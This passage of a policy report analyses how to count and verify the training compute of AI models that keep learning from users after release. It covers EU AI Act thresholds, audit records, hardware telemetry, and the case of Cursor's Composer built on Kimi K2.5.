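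A developer could make the updates easier to check by training on separate chips. In the example, an auditor could then compare the update-only figure with the running time of about 290 chips. But separate hardware can slow the system down, because the two groups of chips have to exchange data and weights, and it would stop the developer from training on serving chips when demand is low.

Even complete separation would not show which served passes contributed to training, because a chip does the same work to produce an answer whether the developer later trains on it or deletes it. For the invented model, the total for all 8,000 chips matches only the broadest count, which includes every update and every served pass. The other counts depend on records of what happened to the data.

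### Why a cloud provider may not notice

Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, so a cloud provider might be able to check their claims. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how a provider could recognise very large training runs from information it already has. A customer that rents many chips connected by a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning such a run. The provider can then tell from the length of the rental whether the customer could have completed a run above a given size.

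These signs would fit the invented model's original training, which used 8,000 connected chips for a month. They are much weaker evidence of what happens after release, because the developer still rents about 8,000 chips but now uses them mainly to serve users, with less than 4% going to updates. A fast network is not conclusive either, since large models also need several connected chips to answer users.

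Frequent updates are also small. If the developer updates the model every five hours, each update takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the EU threshold, and the whole fleet could finish it in about 11 minutes. No single job would look like a frontier training run, and to get the monthly total the cloud provider would have to recognise and add up 144 updates.

Erben and colleagues note that usage data from cloud providers generally gives only an upper limit on training compute. For the invented model, that limit would include all the serving. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies. If the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same group, as at Google, the provider's evidence is not independent. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would often need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary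 arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage records to support their own figures.

### Detecting training from outside the chip

Researchers have begun to test whether physical measurements can distinguish training from serving. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electric current that a GPU drew while running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software separated training from inference and from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The step that applies new weights was particularly easy to recognise.

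*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Small updates mixed in with inference were much harder to detect with the first version of the method, though later versions did better. The method also requires readings that the chip's operator cannot falsify.

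*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the closest test to a live loop. Kimpson recorded the current during ordinary serving and idle time, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 periods in which a chip alternated between serving and training, usually within a few seconds. The experiment used one GPU and a model of only 168 million parameters, so it does not show that the method would work across thousands of chips.

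Kimpson also found that an alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model, because the software also flagged other undeclared work and a training run that discarded every update. It detects departures from what the operator declared. A company that openly learns from its users would declare its training, so the regulator would have to measure how much training took place, which is harder than detecting it.

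If sensors could reliably record when each chip was training, an auditor could use the hardware formula to check the update-only figure. The auditor could not confirm the wider counts this way, because a chip draws the same current while answering a user, whatever the developer later does with the answer.

Detection may also become harder as methods change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers rely on training and inference having different patterns of computation, which may become more alike. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says number formats are already an unreliable clue, because developers sometimes train with low-precision numbers too. It suggests monitoring changes to the weights in a chip's memory, and estimates that this could be feasible within three years. Such a monitor would detect when a live loop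 loaded new weights. It might also flag models that rewrite their fast weights with every document, though many people would not call that training.

### The 20% exemption

Erben and colleagues propose an exemption under which a provider would certify that the activities it does not track in detail account for less than 20% of total training compute. The regulator could still ask for a full account of any technique that seemed risky.

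They chose 20% because of the error in the estimates themselves. When two methods differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean of their estimates is about 18% above the lower one, and they rounded this up to 20%. They also argue that errors of this size rarely matter because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten.

In the example, the developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release, so when the total reaches 10^25, compute added since release makes up exactly 20% of it. Under the update-only rule, this happens after 6.7 months. Until then, the developer could certify that its updates were below 20% and leave them out of its detailed records. The exemption would expire when the model entered the systemic-risk class.

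Counting served passes makes both events happen sooner, but they still happen at the same time, because the additions must still total 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Any model that starts at 80% of the threshold or more can cross it while its later training is still within the exemption. The regulator would get more warning with a smaller model. If the developer had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP before release, updates would make up 20% of the total after about four months, more than a year before the model reached 10^25 FLOP.

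The allowance covers all untracked activities together, so it may run out earlier. If the developer had already left 4 × 10^23 FLOP of its original training untracked, the updates would use up the rest of the allowance after five months, leaving 1.7 months of detailed tracking before the threshold.

A regulator could avoid the problem by basing the exemption on how close the model is to the threshold. It might let a developer ignore only activities that could not plausibly close the remaining gap within, say, a year. The invented model's updates add 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year, almost twice the gap, so the developer would have to track them from the start. This would not be much of a burden, since the developer would mainly need to count the tokens in each update.

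### The logs an auditor would need

Erben and colleagues want providers to keep records of the computing cluster, its utilisation, the length of training, the model's architecture and the estimation method for any model. An auditor could use these to check the figure at release. A loop that continues after release requires more records, which the table lists for each rule.

| Rule | Records needed | Evidence to compare them with |
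|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at first release | Records of the original training, and the date on which users first had access | Bills for the training cluster; launch announcements |
| Update-only | Tokens in each update, including repeated use; which weights it changed; the checkpoints before and after | Running time of the training chips; a repeat of selected updates |
| Contribution, trained tokens | The update records, plus a link from each training example to the original request, its length and the model version that answered it | Customers' bills for a sample of requests |
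| Contribution, all logged tokens | The same links for every answer considered, including rejected ones, plus dated rules for logging and selection | A repeat of the selection on a sample of traffic |
| Contribution, all served tokens | The update records, plus all tokens processed by each version, with cached tokens listed separately | Total tokens billed; running time of the whole fleet |

For most of these checks, the developer would not have to share users' conversations with the auditor. A request number, a token count and a model version are enough to calculate the compute, and the developer could keep these records after deleting the conversations.

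Repeating an update is a stronger test, but it requires the training data. The auditor would choose an update at random, start from the checkpoint before it, run the same training step on the same data, and compare the result with the checkpoint after it. The two should be very close, though not identical. With 144 updates a month, repeating two of them would add about 1.4% to the compute used for updates. If the invented model has no inactive weights and each weight takes two bytes, a checkpoint takes 200 gigabytes and a month of checkpoints takes about 29 terabytes, which is manageable for a company with 8,000 such chips.

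The checkpoints would also help reveal missing updates. Each update should start from the weights the previous one produced, and the last checkpoint should match the weights now serving users. An update missing from the records will leave an unexplained change between two checkpoints. An auditor would need access to the serving system to check the weights in use, since in-cell learning shows that a model can change while its released file stays the same. The checkpoints would not reveal training that the developer tried and discarded, but none of the rules applied here would count that training unless it helped produce the later weights.

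Rejected answers are the hardest part to verify, because they leave no trace in the weights. A developer that deleted its records of half the answers it had scored would appear to have chosen from a smaller pool. In the example, reducing the recorded pool from 20% of traffic to 10% cuts the monthly addition from 7 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP and delays the threshold from 2.9 months to four. The auditor could look for deletions by comparing the log with the selection software's own counters, or by checking whether the chosen answers scored implausibly well for the best half of the recorded pool. But the developer could also actually shrink the pool by logging less traffic. It would then train on the same number of tokens, though they would be slightly worse on average.

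## What developers must report, and when

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches 10^25 FLOP or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects the notification to give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and to describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

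Reporting compute to two significant figures is coarse for a model that keeps learning. Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the reported number changes in steps of 10^24. Updates add 3 × 10^23 FLOP a month to the hypothetical model used earlier to compare the counting rules, so it could train for more than three months without changing the reported number.

The date matters more for the systemic-risk duties, which begin when the model meets the threshold, not when the provider notifies the Commission. The invented model meets it after 2.9 months if the developer counts the passes behind all logged tokens, and after 6.7 months if it counts only updates. Counting only updates therefore delays the risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties by almost four months. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as systemic-risk and fine the provider up to 3%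 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, but it must comply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties stop, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A live loop changes some of those facts, such as benchmark scores, slightly every few hours, and the Commission has not said how much change counts as substantial.

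### When a provider knows

The Commission reasons that developers of ordinary models plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance. They should therefore estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and colleagues list six points at which a developer learns more about a model's final training compute. The earliest is infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, when the estimate is still very uncertain. The last is the end of training, when the figure is exact but it is too late for preventive measures. They favour reporting when the developer commits its chips to the final pre-training run, usually days to two weeks before the run starts. They would add a fuller report after training and another once the model is final.

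A live loop has no such commitment, because its compute depends on future use. The Act also sets no time limit on "will be met", and a loop that adds a steady amount of compute will pass any fixed threshold if it runs long enough. If the developer of the invented model trained on only 1% of its traffic, updates would take 33 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, the Act might require the developer to notify at launch, although it could well replace the model before the updates reached that threshold.

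For continuous training, Heim and colleagues propose that a provider give notice when it commits to a training regime projected to cross the threshold within a set time-frame. This would limit how far ahead the provider has to look, but they do not propose a length for the time-frame. The table shows the results of three lengths for the invented model, assuming steady traffic and a forecast that the developer keeps renewing.

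| Time-frame | Updates only | Updates and passes behind trained tokens | Updates and passes behind all logged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.7 months after launch | 2 months after launch | At launch |
| 6 months | 0.7 months after launch | At launch | At launch |
| 12 months | At launch | At launch | At launch |

With a 12-month time-frame, the provider notifies at launch under all three counts, so the regulator gets a warning before anyone has decided which passes count as training. A time-frame this long also produces more false alarms. If traffic halved just after launch, for example, updates would take 13 months to reach the threshold, and the notification would have been premature.

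Developers have to renew the forecast because they make a commitment only once, and traffic can later exceed their expectations. The Commission's instruction to keep monitoring compute covers this case, but the Commission does not say how far ahead developers should look.

### The one-third criterion

Under the AI Act, the Commission treats a company that adapts another developer's model as the provider of the modified model, and therefore responsible for it, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

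Sometimes the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. It then uses a third of the relevant threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

Most models in either class used more compute than the threshold for that class, so the fallback is usually stricter than the real test. A company therefore has a reason to make an estimate if it can.

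The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

### Composer and Kimi K2.5

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 32 billion active parameters. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, starting from an earlier model, Kimi K2. Digital Applied (2026) puts Kimi K2's training at 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6N estimate, the two stages together took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which is about 2 × 10^24.

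Cursor appears to have used far more. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the Commission's criterion. For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%, nearly six times the base model's.

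On these figures, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 under the Act if the model counts as general-purpose and is on the EU market. The Commission has providers include the compute behind any weights they start from, so the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the systemic-risk threshold, although neither model would exceed it without Cursor's training. The estimate is rough because Robinson gave a share and not a number of operations.

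Cursor could object that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, but its examples, such as models that transcribe speech or play chess, are much narrower than Composer. It also treats code as a kind of text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that edits code but also answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs.

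Who carried out the modification could also matter. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' training and inference platform. But according to its technical report, Cursor runs its own trainer and sends the changed weights to Fireworks after every step. This suggests that Cursor is the modifier and Fireworks is its supplier.

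The question will not arise for the larger model that Cursor and SpaceXAI are training from scratch, because there is no earlier developer.

### Whether small updates add up

Composer passes the one-third criterion because of its training before release. Suppose another company put Kimi K2.5 straight into a product and trained it only on users' responses, using five billion tokens every five hours. Each update would take about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one six-thousandth of the original training compute. No single update would meet the criterion, but together they would pass it after about 14 months.

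The Commission does not say whether successive modifications by another company should be added together. It refers to "the modification" in the singular, so a company could assess each update separately. The company could even compare each update only with the version just before it, and a live loop would then never meet the criterion.

The rule's purpose supports adding the updates together. The Commission chose a third as the threshold because it expects that much compute to change a model significantly, and 2,000 small updates can do that as well as one large one. If they were counted separately, a company could avoid the duties by splitting up its training. The Commission also treats all later development by a model's own provider as part of one lifecycle, but that doesn't settle whether to add the updates here, because the company is not yet a provider.

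If the company could not estimate the compute behind its base model, and that model was not in the systemic-risk class, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply. The company's updates would pass it in about a week.

Whether served passes count as training compute depends on the base model. The Commission applies its cumulative definition to models in the systemic-risk class and its narrow definition to all others. In the example, counting served passes would shorten the 14 months to a little over ten.

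The criterion also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so the second company does not become a provider. The first developer's own total is still 9 × 10^24, so it appears that neither has to notify. Heim and colleagues would require notification once the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

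### Documentation and data summaries

Providers of most general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, even for models far below 10^25 FLOP. As Heim and colleagues quote it, Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computational resources used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request, so the public may never see it.

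The Commission sets no interval for updating the documentation. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours could keep a running log of its updates.

A provider below the threshold may also have two correct figures, one under the Commission's narrow definition and one under its cumulative definition.

The summary of training content is public, unlike the technical documentation. The Commission's template for it requires a provider to state whether it trained on data from people's interactions with the model. A provider that continues training on new data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A five-hour training loop produces about 875 checkpoints in six months. The summary can show that a company learns from its users, but not how much training took place, because it describes data rather than computation.

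*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists Composer 2.5's additional pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. If Cursor is the provider, its summary has to cover that data but need not cover the data Moonshot used.

Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's design, abilities and limits. Moonshot's card gives enough information to estimate the compute used before release. But a card written at release covers later updates only if the developer revises it.

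Cursor publishes a good deal about how Composer learns after release, but its technical report gives no total in FLOP. If the "billions of tokens" behind each five-hour cycle means between two and nine billion, and the trainer uses each token once, a year of updates takes between 7 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That range runs from well under to well over one-third of Kimi K2.5's training compute.

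### Energy for training and for answering

The phrase "energy consumption of the model" could cover training, use or both. In the documentation form that accompanies the EU's code of practice, providers report the energy used for training and a benchmarked amount of computation for inference. The benchmark indicates how much computation a fixed amount of output requires, not how much output the model has produced for customers.

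Moving served passes into the training total raises energy use more than the FLOP count. In the invented example, a served FLOP takes about four times as much chip time as a training FLOP, because serving uses the chips less efficiently. If each chip draws 700 watts, a month of updates uses about 150 megawatt-hours. Adding the passes behind all logged tokens brings this to about 940 megawatt-hours, more than six times as much, while the FLOP count becomes only 2.3 times as large. Chips may draw less power when working below capacity, which would narrow the gap.

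### What a securities filing can show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing, is a rare public account of what a leading developer spends on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense with revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year. As Downing reported, Anthropic attributes less than a third of that expense to serving customers.

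Another published figure gives a similar result. Palazzolo's article is headlined *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If 85% is the share of first-half revenue left after paying for serving, then serving cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill.

The share of Anthropic's FLOP that went to customers could differ from 27%, partly because Anthropic pays different prices for similar chips. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. About half was under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If the short-term price were double, that half of the spending would buy only a third of the compute. The division of FLOP between research and serving would then depend on which work ran on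 the more expensive chips.

Training and inference also differ in how efficiently they use chips. The invented model's updates make up 13% of its monthly FLOP after release but less than 4% of its chip time. A company that split its rental bill according to chip time would report a much smaller share for training than one that counted operations.

The accounts also cover a whole company over a fixed period, whereas a threshold applies to one model from the start of its training. The compute used to generate an answer may have to be added to a model's cumulative total even if the accounts treat it as a serving cost. The ratio of revenue to compute spending is no better a guide, because the spending includes more than serving customers, as the research firm Sacra notes. Sacra puts the ratio at 1.72 for the third quarter.

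### Figures without a date or a rule

A year after release, the developer of the invented model could truthfully report its training compute as 8 × 10^24 FLOP if it counted only up to release, 1.2 × 10^25 if it added the updates, or 3.6 × 10^25 if it also added every served pass. A reader given only the first figure might conclude that the model was below the EU threshold, while one given only the third might conclude that it took more than four times as much training as a rival whose developer stopped counting at release.

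Robinson's figure of a quarter has the same weakness, because he may have been comparing operations, chip time or cost. Even if he meant operations, the result depends on which ones Cursor counted. Suppose all of Cursor's share was reinforcement learning in which it generated ten answers for each one it trained on. Counting only the training updates would then reduce Cursor's part from about 1.8 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for Composer 2 would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold instead of more than twice the threshold. The Commission's rule for systemic risk would still count the compute used to generate the rejected answers.

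A developer could make its figures comparable with others by publishing a few items together:

1. The checkpoint that the figure describes, and the date on which counting stopped.
2. The model it started from, and the compute inherited with those weights.
3. The compute used for weight updates, with separate figures for before and after release.
4. The compute used to generate training data and rewards, with served passes listed separately and a note on whether they include rejected or unused answers.
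5. The estimation method and its likely error.

For the invented model after six months, the third item would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release, assuming all of that went to updates, and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP since. The fourth would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the served passes for trained tokens, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for those for all logged tokens. A reader could add these figures to get a total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the update-only rule, 1.04 × 10^25 if the passes for trained tokens are included, or 1.22 × 10^25 if the passes for all logged tokens are included.
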